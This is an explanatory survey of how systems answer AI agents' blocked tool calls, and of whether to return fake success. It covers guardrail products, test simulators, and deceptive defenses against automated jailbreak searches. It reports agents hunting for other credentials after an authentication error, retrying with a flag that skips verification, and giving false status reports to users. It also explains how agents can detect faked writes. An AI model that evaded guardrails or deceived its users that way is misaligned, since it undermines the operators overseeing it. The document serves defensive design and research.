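# Fake-success responses to blocked AI agent actions, and why they are hard to keep consistent

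## What a fake-success response is

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly issuing commands to other software and reading the results. Developers often put a check between the agent and that software so that a rule, a monitoring program or a person can block a command before it takes effect. A fake-success response is a reply to a blocked command that reads as though the command had worked.

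Suppose an agent is repairing a web service that drops slow connections. It finds the line `timeout = 30` in a settings file and issues a command to change 30 to 60. The agent doesn't have permission to change that file, so the check stops the write. The agent still receives the message "File written successfully". The file contains 30, but the agent will proceed as if it contained 60. It may restart the service, run a test, and tell its user that the fault is gone.

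### The agent loop and the interception point

The model inside an agent only produces text, so it relies on a surrounding program to access files or networks. The program starts each cycle by sending the model a message history, which contains the instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and everything that has happened so far. The model replies with text that includes a tool call, a command to outside software that names a tool, such as `write_file`, and gives its arguments, such as the path and the new contents. The program extracts the call and, if nothing intervenes, runs the tool. It then adds the output to the history and sends the whole history back to the model, which makes another call or ends the task. In the sample code of Agent Patterns Lab, a collection of agent designs, a single line adds the output as a message with the role "tool".

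An interception layer sits between the model's call and the tool. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source one. Code on the agent's side watches for tool calls in the model's responses, sends each tool's name and arguments to a separate server, and suspends execution until it receives a decision. The server collects every string in the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, compares the strings with 22 patterns of dangerous content, and checks the call against the operator's policies. If the server stops the call, the call is a blocked action, meaning a tool call that a rule, monitor or person has stopped before it took effect.

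When an action is blocked, the tool does not run, so there is no real output to add to the history. The layer has to supply the text itself, and it can supply any text. Apart from that text, the model can learn about the state of the disk or the network only by making more tool calls.

A bug report on the forum of Archestra, a platform that applies policies to agents' tool calls, illustrates this dependence. Some platforms run a second check after a tool has finished but before the model reads the output. A user had set Archestra to withhold the output at that stage. The agent called a tool to create an issue (an entry in a project's task list) on the code-hosting site GitHub. The tool created the issue, but Archestra replaced the output with a notice that policy had blocked the content. The model then told the user that policy had blocked the call, "so the issue wasn't created". A member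 of the Archestra team suspected that the user's prompt, which mentioned blocking, had confused a small model. The user then posted logs of the same error from a clean session with a plain request.

This was the reverse of a fake success, a real success that looked like a failure, and the evidence for it comes from one user's logs. In a fake success, the environment misleads the agent. That is different from an agent misleading its user, though the Archestra logs show how the first can cause the second without any dishonesty in the model.

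### The possible answers to a blocked call

An operator who will not let the timeout change go through has at least six ways to answer the agent.

| Answer | What the agent reads | What happens to the real file |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | A refusal, often with a reason | Nothing |
| Wait for approval | Nothing until a person decides, then the real result or a refusal | It changes only if the person agrees |
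| Silence or timeout | An empty result, or no result within the time limit | Nothing |
| Labelled dry-run placeholder | A reply marked as a dry run, perhaps with the arguments repeated | Nothing |
| Fake success | "File written successfully" | Nothing |
| Staged execution | The real result of the write, made in a disposable copy | Nothing, unless the operator later keeps the copy's changes |

Many command-line programs print nothing when they succeed, so an agent may take an empty reply for success even though nobody set out to deceive it. Staged execution differs from faking more than the table suggests, because the write actually happens in a copy. A later read of the copy returns 60 because that is the value stored there.

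A fake success reports a change that was not made to the system's state, which is everything a later command could read, including files, records, processes, clocks and remote accounts. A real write to the settings file would have changed several parts of the state, including the line itself, the file's modification time and, after a restart, how long the service waits before dropping a slow connection. The simplest way to fake the write is with a stub, a fixed, prewritten reply that changes none of these things and keeps no record of what it has claimed. The agent can therefore expose a stub with a cross-check, which is a look at separate evidence that should agree with an earlier reply. For example, it could reopen the file or time a slow connection. An agent need not be suspicious to do this, since rereading a file after editing it is ordinary careful work. For the claim to hold up, the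 system has to build some of the missing state, for instance with an overlay, a private layer that shows the agent its own changes on top of an untouched original.

### What agent guardrails return today

Most documented guardrails refuse openly. The AEGIS server, for example, returns "allow", "block" or "pending". In one published example, a database query contains a hidden second command that would delete an audit log. The server returns the decision "block", a risk level of "critical" and a note that identifies the deletion command. In the AEGIS demonstration, the agent then told the user that the system had rejected the request.

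A "pending" decision sends the call to a person. The agent's side checks for a verdict every two seconds for up to five minutes. No tool runs and nobody queries the model during the wait, so the model receives no false information. Yuan and colleagues report that their system stopped all 48 attacks in a suite they assembled from known techniques, which is weak evidence about new ones. It also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, all of them legitimate database queries with an "or" condition that resembled an attack. Because of such errors, some honest callers will get the same reply a guard gives to attackers.

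Other products differ mainly in who receives the refusal. LiteLLM, a proxy for language-model requests, has a *Tool Permission Guardrail* that sends the calling program an error naming the denied tool. In the example code of OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a check on the user's input raises an exception, which the program running the agent catches. Cloudera's *Guardrails in Agent Studio* lists separate checks before a tool runs and before the model processes the tool's output. A check that fires either returns an error message to the caller or masks the sensitive data.

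API7, which makes a gateway for agent traffic, puts the refusal in the tool result, where the model will read it. The gateway uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. MCP distinguishes malformed requests from well-formed requests that fail, and API7 treats a policy block as the second kind. The web response therefore carries the ordinary success code, 200, but the tool result inside it has the flag `isError` set to true and a sentence naming the guardrail that blocked the call. Turning this refusal into a fake success would only require clearing the flag and replacing the sentence, but handling the agent's next call is harder.

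PolicyLayer's *What is a Policy Action (Allow/Deny/Log)?* argues against including such options. PolicyLayer, another vendor of policy checks for MCP, allows a call, denies it, or allows it and flags it for audit. It rejects further actions, such as redirecting or transforming a call, because it says they make a policy harder to reason about, and it promises that "there is no hidden behaviour." A denial can carry a custom message, for example that an amount exceeds the limit of 1,000 and that the agent should reduce it and retry. This message is useful to an honest agent, and a fake success would withhold it.

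GitHub lets an agent keep working without falsely telling it that its action succeeded. In GitHub's agent workflows, the agent has only read permission. When it asks to create an issue, a gateway records the request and returns an identifier, and a separate job with write permission later carries out the requests that pass its checks. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the identifier "acknowledges recording, not execution success". GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) also provides temporary identifiers for things that do not exist yet, so the agent can draft a comment on an issue it has only requested. If a request fails, any request that depends on it also fails. GitHub's *Staged Mode* describes a preview setting in which the workflow skips every write and shows a person what it would have written. Despite its name, this setting is not staged execution as the table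 uses the term, because the write never runs anywhere.

### Invented replies in test tools

Developers who test agents want to watch an agent work through a whole task without charging a card or sending an email. An error at the first step would spoil the test, so their tools return made-up results.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, has an experimental feature of this kind, which ADK's *Environment simulation for evaluations* sets out. The simulator intercepts tool calls during a test run and deals with each one in a fixed order:

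1. It goes through the prewritten replies and errors, called injections, that the developer has attached to the tool. An injection can depend on particular arguments or fire with a set probability. The first one that applies goes back to the agent at once.
2. If no injection applies, the simulator can have a language model write a mock reply. This model examines the descriptions of all the agent's tools to find dependencies, such as an order number that `create_order` produces and `get_order` needs. The simulator also keeps a store of the items created during the session. A request for an order that the agent never created gets a "not found" error.
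3. If the developer has not listed the tool in the configuration, the real tool runs.

ADK's example of a fixed success is the status "ok" with the order number ORD-9999. This is a stub in the strict sense, so an agent that placed two orders would receive the same number for both. The second step does better because the simulator model (a language model that writes the replies a real tool would have given) can consult a store. The third step can go wrong if a developer lists `create_order` in the configuration but omits `get_order`. The agent then receives an invented order number and looks it up in the real database, which has no such order. Strands Agents' *ToolSimulator*, a similar test tool, also uses a language model to write the replies. One reason its makers give is that static mocks break when a task runs over several turns.

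The library ai-tool-guard, which checks tool calls against policies, avoids the problem by labelling its replies. Its *Simulation and Dry-Run* describes a dry-run mode in which no tool executes. Each call returns an object containing `dryRun: true`, the name of the tool and the arguments. The policy engine still evaluates every call and records its decision, so the developer can see what the policy would have blocked. In the timeout example, the agent would get back its own request, marked as a dry run, with no indication that the file had changed. The library can also replay a recorded list of calls through a policy. In one example, the policy denies one of three calls, an attempt to read a system password file. Consistency does not matter in a replay because there is no agent to read the replies and decide what to do next.

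A small change in wording turns this kind of placeholder into a fake success. Katta's *Run Your Agent in Shadow Mode Before You Trust It With Production* presents a library that records an agent's intended actions on real traffic without executing them. Each tool returns an empty value by default. Katta advises developers whose agents act on the results to set a return value that keeps the agent going, such as the status "ok", and writes that "the agent thinks the tools ran". In agent-shadow-mode's *Crate agent_shadow_mode*, the documentation of a Rust library built on the same idea, the placeholder for a skipped card charge has the status "shadowed", which is honest because it doesn't report the charge as successful.

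The stub in Katta's code returns the same value for every tool, so the agent gets an identical reply after creating a ticket, sending an email or updating a record. If the developer also wraps a tool that reads files, the agent gets "ok" instead of a file's contents. Katta acknowledges that an agent that bases decisions on such results may behave differently from one with real tools. This limits what a developer can learn from the recorded actions, especially those late in a task.

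### Fake success outside testing

A short search found no deployed agent product whose documentation describes responding to a blocked call with fake success. The closest candidate is Agent-Airlock, an open-source firewall for tool calls. In its main example, the firewall openly refuses an agent's attempt to delete everything on a disk, returning the word "blocked" with the matching rule and a suggested fix. Its table of protections also includes the line "Honeypot returns fake data instead of errors", and the project page for a later version lists "honeypot deception" among its modules. A honeypot is a decoy that its owner builds for others to attack or misuse, so that the owner can watch what they do. Returning fake data in response to a request for secrets is similar to fake success, but neither page describes what an agent would see after a blocked write or how the firewall would respond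 to the agent's follow-up.

In *Stop returning the same "blocked" error from your agent guardrail*, Jain, who maintains Agent-Airlock, argues that identical refusals help an attacker's automated search. Jain proposes returning a plausible reply with no real effect behind it, and varying its form, wording and delay. The article sketches this in a few lines of pseudocode but doesn't implement the function that would invent the reply. Jain also warns that the method makes a developer's own false alarms harder to debug, and recommends logging the true reason for the block where the agent cannot see it.

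Some deceptive defenses return an error instead of a fake success. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) adds three decoy tools to an agent's tool list, with names such as `exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server`, which no legitimate task would need. An agent that calls one has very probably followed an attacker's hidden instructions. The decoy returns an error because the call alone has already warned the operator. The operator needs a believable reply only when they want the agent to continue afterwards.

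## Why hide a block from the agent, and what that costs honest work

A caller that receives a refusal learns that a check blocked the request, and can then change the request and try again. Jain objects to identical refusals for this reason. Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, express the objection as a probability model, which is the most developed argument for deceptive replies. They conclude that an attacker who can keep trying will almost certainly get past a defense that refuses openly, while plausible false replies cap the attacker's chance of success.

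### Refusals as feedback

The attack is largely automatic. One model writes prompts meant to draw a harmful reply from a victim system. A second model, the judge, scores each reply, and the attacker uses the scores to choose and rewrite prompts. Because the judge makes mistakes, the attacker also checks a few of the replies the judge accepted, usually by hand. The defense inspects every reply before release and replaces those it classifies as harmful.

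| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of prompts to which the undefended victim would reply harmfully | 1 |
| a | Chance that the defense flags a harmless reply | Drops out when q = 1 |
| b | Chance that the defense misses a harmful reply | 0.05 |
| f | Chance that the judge accepts a harmless reply | Drops out when q = 1 |
| m | Chance that the judge rejects a harmful reply | 0.10 |
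| g | Chance that the judge accepts a misleading reply | 0.70 |

Suppose first that the defense refuses openly. Most models refuse in predictable words, so Soosahabi and Namsani assume that the judge always recognizes a refusal as a failure. An attempt can then look successful in two ways. Either a harmful reply slips past the defense and the judge accepts it, or a harmless reply passes and the judge accepts it by mistake. The share of apparent successes that are real is

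`real share = q·b·(1 − m) / [q·b·(1 − m) + (1 − q)·(1 − a)·f]`

This assumes that, for any given kind of reply, the judge's errors are independent of the defense's errors. That is a simplification, because two language models may well overlook the same disguised content, which would make real successes harder for the attacker to spot.

The worst case for the defender is q = 1, where every prompt would work if there were no defense. The judge then has no harmless replies to mistake for harmful ones, so every apparent success is real. Each attempt yields one with probability b·(1 − m), and the chance of at least one in N independent attempts is

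`success with refusals = 1 − [1 − b·(1 − m)]^N`

With the example's numbers, b·(1 − m) is 0.045, so the attacker succeeds with probability 37% after ten attempts, 90% after 50 and 99% after 100. A better detector slows this down, but the probability still approaches 1 as attempts continue unless the detector misses nothing. This holds even if the attempts aren't independent, provided the chance of finding an apparent success doesn't shrink to zero as the search goes on. Refusals help the attacker simply because the judge can discard them without error, and the formula doesn't assume that the attacker learns anything subtle from them.

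### How misleading replies cap the attacker

Now suppose the defense replaces each flagged reply with one that looks cooperative and contains nothing usable. The judge accepts such a reply with probability g. In the worst case the real share becomes

`real share = b·(1 − m) / [b·(1 − m) + g·(1 − b)]`

Out of 1,000 harmful attempts in the example, the defense misses 50, and the judge recognizes 45 of those. The other 950 attempts receive misleading replies, and the judge accepts 665 of them. The attacker has 710 apparent successes, of which 45, or 6.3%, are real. If the attacker can verify K of them, then as attempts grow the chance of finding a real one approaches at most

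`limit with misleading replies = 1 − (1 − real share)^K`

The limit is 6.3% for one check, 28% for five, and back up to 96% for 50. More attempts no longer raise it, because they add misleading replies and real successes in the same proportion.

The attacker can also use a stricter judge. When Soosahabi and Namsani pooled six judges and tightened the rule for accepting a reply, the share of fake successes accepted (g) fell from 0.71 to 0.08, while the share of real harmful replies rejected (m) rose from 0.03 to 0.18. Against a defense that misses 5% of harmful replies, this raised the limit on the attacker's chance of finding a real one from 6.7% to 35% with one check, and from 29% to 88% with five. The limit therefore depends heavily on how much effort the attacker is willing to make.

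An operator can also cap the number of attempts without deceiving anyone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check on commands from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent can see when a command is refused, but after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops it and escalates to a person. With the example's numbers, the chance of at least one success is 13% in three attempts and 60% in 20. The cap is weaker against an outside attacker who can open new sessions.

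### Tests against automated attacks

For their experiments, Soosahabi and Namsani built a generator of misleading replies. It writes a friendly opening, expands a shuffled version of the request's own words into about 200 words of harmless text, and ends with a follow-up question. They also tried the simpler method of taking a model with suppressed refusals and instructing it to mislead the attacker, but the model sometimes ignored the instruction and produced harmful text.

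They then ran three published attack programs, PAIR, GPTFuzz and AutoDAN-Turbo, on 50 harmful requests each. The target models were Vicuna, an older chat model, and a version of Llama 3 with its refusals suppressed. A separate moderation model selected which replies to replace. Two other language models checked the apparent successes that did not come from the misleading replies, and a person decided the cases where they disagreed.

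| Attack and victim | Apparent successes, refusals | Real successes, refusals | Apparent successes, misleading replies | Real successes, misleading replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz, Vicuna | 23 | 10 | 48 | 0 |
| GPTFuzz, Llama 3 | 22 | 10 | 48 | 1 |
| PAIR, Vicuna | 8 | 5 | 43 | 0 |
| PAIR, Llama 3 | 12 | 5 | 47 | 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Vicuna | 6 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Llama 3 | 13 | 8 | 26 | 0 |

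Real successes fell from 41 in 300 runs to one. GPTFuzz and PAIR mostly stopped early because their judges had mistaken a misleading reply for a success. GPTFuzz stopped after about seven rounds on average, compared with 34 or more when it received refusals. On Vicuna, however, 45 of 50 AutoDAN-Turbo runs used up their budget without reporting a success, probably because the misleading replies had corrupted the scores AutoDAN-Turbo uses to pick its next strategy.

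Because these attacks did not account for misleading replies, Soosahabi and Namsani warned PAIR's judge about cooperative but useless replies and required two of three repeated replies to pass before PAIR could report success. The attack then had two real successes in 50 against misleading replies and five in 50 against refusals. Fewer attacks still succeeded against misleading replies, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

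### When the agent can check for itself

Soosahabi and Namsani exclude settings where the attacker can directly and easily verify every attempt from external state. They tested conversations, where an attack succeeds if it obtains usable harmful instructions, and a judge has to read the text and form an opinion on whether it did. No test involved a file system, and they call for further evaluation with tool-using agents.

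An agent that can read files is often in the excluded setting. In the timeout example, rereading the settings file takes one command and no judgment. In the formula, K is as large as N, and the misleading reply gives the attacker the same information as a refusal, one command later.

Other actions are harder to check. An agent that emails an outside address usually can't open the recipient's inbox, and a payment may take days to appear on a statement. The probability model fits these cases better, but it also requires somebody to be searching. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page can refine them by watching how an agent responds to each attempt. An honest agent that runs into a single block isn't searching, so misleading it doesn't disrupt a search.

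### Watching what the agent does next

A second reason to fake success is to see what the agent does next. If an agent tries to delete an audit log, the operator may want to know whether the call was a mistake or the first step of a theft. An agent that is told the deletion worked may go on to copy the data that the log would have protected, a step it might never take after a refusal. Honeypot operators have long used decoys for this purpose.

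The method works only while the agent believes the fake. *SSCBench* (2026), a study of tests that feed agents false tool results, distinguishes three cases: a later call reveals the true state before the false result affects the agent's work, reveals it only afterward, or never reveals it. Two runs can end the same way even if the agent had the contradicting evidence in only one of them. So if an agent stops after a faked deletion of a log, the operator has to check what it had read by then. The agent may have had nothing more planned, or it may have reopened the log and found it intact. A model that suspects a test may also change its behavior without mentioning its suspicion.

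Open errors also produce informative behavior. In Anthropic's log of internal incidents, one agent met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Another saw a deployment fail a preliminary check and retried with a flag that skips verification. A fake success would have hidden both tendencies, because neither agent would have had an obstacle to work around.

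### What an honest agent loses

Suppose the check in the timeout example mistakenly blocked a change the user wanted. After an open refusal, the agent could ask for permission or look for a settings file it is allowed to edit. After a fake success, it has no reason to do either.

Anthropic's Claude Code receives each denial as a tool result, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without evading the block. Anthropic writes that a wrong denial "costs a single retry", after which the agent usually finds an alternative. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, also sends the agent an explanation, and reports that the agent can often narrow the action or choose another tool. Both companies are describing their own products, and neither gives a figure for how often the alternative completes the user's task.

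What a notice tells an agent can affect whether it completes its task. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) gave agents tool results that were corrupted but still in the expected format, such as a negative price. A monitor compared each result with patterns from normal runs and, if the result looked wrong, attached a notice that named the problem and listed other tools the agent could use. Across four models, the notices raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. Removing the list of tools eliminated the gain, while extra diagnostic detail made no detectable difference. If blocked calls work the same way, a refusal that names a permitted alternative should help an honest agent more than one that only explains the rule.

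An agent that is openly refused access may still fail to find another way to complete its task. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four models on 30 tasks with real files and databases, each with an alternative route to the answer. When the operating system denied permission to a file, the agents reached the correct answer in only 6.6% of runs. They honestly reported the failure or gave no result in 78.1%, and asserted something false in 15.3%. The main benefit of the refusal in this test was that the user usually did not receive a wrong answer.

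Failures that resembled success had worse consequences. When a tool returned a truncated but plausible result, agents asserted false answers in 38.3% of runs. One agent received half the rows of a table and reported their sum, 32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually 48,750. Kaynar and colleagues also found that in 91% of the runs where a call returned truncated or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once.

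Two other benchmarks had similar results. In *When Tools Fail* (2026), recovery rates were 37.15% lower after failures without an error message than after explicit errors. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), agents that received a plausible but invalid value used it in 42.2% of their follow-up steps. The rate was zero with an error message, which contains no value to use. All three studies corrupted the data that agents read. A false confirmation of a write is a narrower kind of deception, so the percentages may not apply to it, but the agent has just as little reason to doubt the confirmation.

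### False success in ordinary software

Agents already meet false success without anyone intending it. tianpan.co's *When Tools Lie*, a practitioner's article, gives the example of an agent that tells a customer it has sent a confirmation email and credited a refund. Both tools returned success, and a week later the customer complains that neither has arrived. The article traces such cases to several causes:

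- A service accepts a request into a queue, but the program that should process the queue has stopped.
- A database stores a change on one server and doesn't copy it to the server that the agent reads from.
- A tool performs the first half of a combined action, such as creating an invoice and emailing it, and reports success for both halves.

Ye and Dang (2026) document a related fault in searches in *SilentProbe*. They queried a commercial service for people at a certain seniority level in companies of a certain size. The service returned 28,417 results when the size range was written as "51,200", but 160,884 when it was written as "51-200", the same number as with no size limit. The service had ignored "51-200" because it was badly formatted, but it answered every query with the ordinary success code and no error field.

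The remedy for silently failed writes is to read the data back, which also exposes a stub. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) proposes automatic checks on tool results, including one that a later read returns what the agent wrote, but it doesn't test that check. The tianpan.co article recommends that the program around the model do the read itself and withhold the success message until the change is visible.

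If an operator fakes success only in the first reply, a careful honest agent will discover that the write failed, and so will a careful attacker. If the operator also fakes the later reads, this may fool the attacker, but the honest agent's check, which would have caught a dead queue, will confirm a change that never happened.

An imperfect fake can also pass for an ordinary fault. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) lists delayed visibility among its common faults, where a write succeeds but an immediate read still returns the old value. An agent that reads 30 after a "successful" change to 60 may suspect such a delay and write again. Its operator then pays for repeated attempts at a change the system will never allow.

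### Sincere false reports

A fake success also obscures who is responsible when the agent reports something false to its user. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of deception by agents, avoids this problem by returning an explicit error message for every predetermined tool failure in its tasks. It contains 1,532 pairs of tasks, some with such failures. Each pair has a neutral version and a version that adds pressure, a reward, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict of goals.

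In one template, an agent must download inspection evidence for an aircraft maintenance record, but the download fails with the error "HTTP 404" (file not found). The agent must then write a status report for someone who can't see its files or tool logs. It can truthfully report the failed download and mark the record as pending. If it claims to have the evidence, it contradicts a message it has just read, so the false claim can be identified and attributed to the model. Across all the tool-use tasks, the nine models deceived in 2% to 24% of neutral cases and in 27% to 81% of cases with an inducement, so open errors don't ensure honest reports.

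If the download tool had returned a false success, an honest agent and a dishonest one could have written the same report. An operator who reviews logs for signs of dishonesty would face this ambiguity after every fake. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) shows one way to distinguish the cases, using a test program that records whether each operation ran while the agent sees only the altered reply. With such a record, the operator can clear the agent later, but the user has still received a false report that somebody has to correct.

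### How often a fake would land on honest work

Anthropic has published error rates that allow a rough estimate. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, the full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. On a small sample of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, it missed 17%. The table applies both rates to 100,000 calls under three assumptions about how common harmful calls are.

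| Harmful calls | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that hit harmless calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 98% |

If the operator answered every block with a fake success, the last column would be the share of fakes that landed on harmless calls. Blocks on harmful and harmless calls are equally common when about one call in 200 is harmful. Below that rate, most fakes would mislead an agent that had done nothing wrong. Catching more of the harmful calls barely changes this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the check caught 89% of dangerous commands in a controlled study. Using that figure would lower the middle row only from 83% to 82%. To mislead fewer harmless agents, the operator would have to reduce false alarms or reserve fakes for calls that a harmless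 task would almost never make.

In the same announcement, Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include at least one denial, but it does not separate correct denials from mistaken ones. If every denial had been replaced with a fake success, the agent in roughly one in ten of those sessions would have continued with a false belief about its own work.

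Even correct blocks would mostly stop agents that have no hostile aims. Anthropic tuned its check to catch overeager agents and honest mistakes, such as deleting shared branches after a vague request to clean up, and says it does not currently see models pursuing goals of their own. An agent that has misjudged its permissions is still trying to do the user's task, and an open refusal lets it correct the mistake.

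## Faked file writes: later reads and repeated commands

After changing a setting, an agent may reread the file, list its changes for the user, or restart the program that reads the setting. If the write was faked, most of these steps show that nothing changed.

### Five checks on the settings file

Suppose the interception layer in the timeout example fakes only the reply to the write and lets every later command run on the real system.

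| Next command | After a real write | After a stub |
|---|---|---|
| Read the file | `timeout = 60` | `timeout = 30` |
| List its size and modification time | Same size, new time | Same size, old time |
| Compute a checksum | A new value | The value from before the edit |
| Ask version control for changes | One line removed, one added | No changes |
| Restart the service and hold a slow connection open | The connection drops after 60 seconds | The connection drops after 30 seconds |

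The stub gets the size right only because 30 and 60 have the same number of digits. A change to 120 would have added a byte. A checksum is a short value computed from a file's contents, and it almost certainly changes if any byte does. To check the edit, the agent can compare the file's checksum with one from before the edit or one computed from the text it meant to write.

An operator might try to repair only the first row by altering every read of the file's contents so that the agent sees 60. Git, the version-control program, could still report no changes, because it compares the file's size and time stamps with its earlier records and normally doesn't reread the contents if they match. With the plain stub, the agent sees one false message and consistent evidence against it. After the partial repair, the agent sees a file that reads 60 but has an old modification time, while the file's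 service still cuts connections at 30 seconds. That combination is harder to explain as an ordinary failed write.

### What a consistent view requires

Databases that keep copies of the same data on several servers can produce similar contradictions without any deception. For example, a user changes a password on one server, then tries to log in through another that hasn't received the change, and it rejects the new password as invalid. Database designers have therefore defined session guarantees, which keep one user's or program's view consistent across servers. A session is the sequence of reads and writes that user or program makes. In the definitions below, DB(S) is the ordered list of writes that server S has received by the time of the operation, and relevant(R) is the smallest set of writes that fully determines the result of read R.

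| Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|
| Read your writes | If read R follows write W and server S answers R, then DB(S) contains W |
| Monotonic reads | If R1 precedes R2 and server S2 answers R2, then DB(S2) contains relevant(R1) |
| Writes follow reads | If R1 precedes W2, every server that has W2 also has relevant(R1), ordered before W2 |
| Monotonic writes | If W1 precedes W2, every server that has W2 also has W1, ordered before W2 |

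These conditions apply to a fake if we treat the real disk as one server and the agent's false picture as another. The claimed write exists only in the false picture. Read-your-writes fails as soon as a reply comes from the real disk. Monotonic reads fails if one command shows 60 and a later one shows 30.

Under read-your-writes, the agent may still read a value other than 60 if another program has changed the line since. Some companies run software that restores approved settings automatically, so an agent that finds 30 might reasonably blame that software. But the software would have updated the file's modification time, and a stub leaves the old one. A real storage system can also report to the program that it can't meet a guarantee, whereas an operator who did so would reveal the fake.

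The other two guarantees protect everyone who uses the data, including people who never see the agent's session. Suppose the service sits behind a proxy, a program that passes requests to it, and the agent is allowed to edit the proxy's settings. After reading the fake timeout of 60 seconds, the agent sets the proxy to wait 65 seconds for an answer. That write takes effect, so the real proxy now waits 65 seconds for a service that times out after 30. This violates writes-follow-reads. The layer violates monotonic writes if it fakes the addition of a function to a protected library and then lets the agent edit a program to call that function. The program will fail because the function isn't in the real library.

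The operator can avoid such half-finished changes by diverting the later writes too, but must then know which ones depend on the fake. The same problem arises in databases, where tracing which writes affected the result of a complicated query can take a lot of computation, so a server may count every write it has received as relevant. An equally cautious operator would keep all of the agent's writes off the real system after the first fake, including the permitted ones.

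### Repeated commands

An agent may repeat a command because a connection broke or a check returned the old value. An open refusal is easy to keep consistent, since the file hasn't changed and the same command should fail the same way. After a real success, the correct response to a repeated command is often different.

| Command issued twice | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Create `notes.txt`, refusing to overwrite | Success | The file already exists |
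| Delete `old.log` | Success | No such file |
| Replace the text `timeout = 30` with `timeout = 60` | Success | Old text not found |
| Append a line to a file | Success, one line longer | Success, two lines longer |
| Overwrite a whole file with the same contents | Success | Success |

The third row shows the timeout edit in the form many coding agents use. The agent gives the old text and its replacement, and the tool returns an error if it can't find the old text. If the agent repeats the edit and a stub returns success both times, the second success implies that the line still read `timeout = 30` after the first edit had supposedly changed it.

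With an append, the two status messages may be identical, so the agent has to check the file's contents or length to see the difference. Some Unix commands, such as `mkdir -p` and `rm -f`, hide the problem altogether. They report success even when the folder already exists or the file is already gone, so a fixed reply to a repeated call is correct.

A believable reply to a repeated command depends on the order of everything the agent appears to have done to the file, not just on the number of attempts. If the agent deletes a file, recreates it and deletes it again, the second deletion should appear to succeed.

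Microsoft built a fake deletion that handles this. Microsoft's *Using the VirtualizeDeleteFile Fix* describes an option in Windows Vista and Windows 7 for programs that insist on deleting a file they have no permission to delete. Its stated purpose is "to trick the application into believing that the deletion was successful." When Windows denies the deletion, the fix clears the error, returns success and adds the file to a list of virtually deleted files. It then uses the list to alter other replies:

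- A second attempt to delete the file returns "file not found".
- A search for the file, a request for its attributes or an attempt to move it fails as though the file were missing.
- An attempt to open the existing file also returns "file not found".
- An attempt to create the file goes ahead and removes the name from the list. The fix changes the request to one that overwrites any existing file, presumably because the original is still on the disk.

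Faking one operation thus required changing five. But the list of altered functions doesn't include `FindNextFile`, which programs use to get each entry in a folder after the first, so a full folder listing might still show the deleted file.

### When a lost write does no harm

Some programs never use the data they failed to write. *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (Rinard, Cadar and colleagues, 2004) describes a compiler that lets programs continue after losing writes to memory. The programs contained errors that made them write past the end of a buffer, a fixed-size block of memory. Attackers exploit such errors to overwrite other data or insert their own code. The compiler adds a check to each memory access. If a write is invalid, the program silently discards it and continues. If a read is invalid, the program receives an invented value.

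"Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing" reports tests on the Apache web server, the Sendmail mail server, the mail readers Pine and Mutt, and the file manager Midnight Commander. With an ordinary compiler, known errors in these programs corrupted memory and could crash them or let an attacker in. A compiler that stopped the program at the first memory error made Sendmail unusable, because Sendmail had such an error each time it woke up to check for mail. When the compiler instead made the programs discard invalid writes and continue, all five kept serving their users. The researchers also ran their own website on the altered Apache for nine months, with about 400 outside requests a day, and saw no unusual behavior.

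The reasons differed from program to program:

- Apache lost the positions of matched pieces of a web address beyond the tenth. Its rules refer to those pieces with a single digit, so no rule could have used the missing ones.
- Pine lost the end of an overlong sender name in its message list. The list showed only the beginning of long names, and other code produced the full name when the user opened the message.
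- Mutt sent the mail server a folder name with the end missing. The server replied that no such folder existed, which Mutt already knew how to handle.

In each case the damage also stayed within one request. Rinard and colleagues call this a short error propagation distance, meaning that an error in one computation has little or no effect on later ones. They expected the method to suit servers and to work less well for programs in which a single error can affect much of the result, such as many numerical programs.

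Inventing values for reads took more care than discarding writes. Midnight Commander sometimes searched past the end of a buffer for a slash, and would have searched forever if the invented values had never included one. The compiler supplied a sequence that ran through all the small integers, with extra zeros and ones because programs read those values most often. This gave a loop a good chance of reading the value that would end it.

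Errors tend to propagate further through an agent's task than through a web request. The claim that the timeout is 60 stays in the message history, where it can influence every later decision. Losing a write to a scratch file that nobody opens again would be as harmless as Apache's missing positions. But the experiments don't show that it's harmless to lose a write to a setting the agent is about to test.

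The opposite danger arises when the blocked action would have made the program safer. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes lessons from building Janus, a sandbox that decides which system calls (requests to the operating system) a program may make. Many Unix programs start with full administrator rights and then give them up by calling `setuid`. If the sandbox denies that call, a program that doesn't check for the error keeps running with those rights. Garfinkel found this fault in several common background programs on the FreeBSD operating system, and advises sandbox builders to allow such calls or stop the program.

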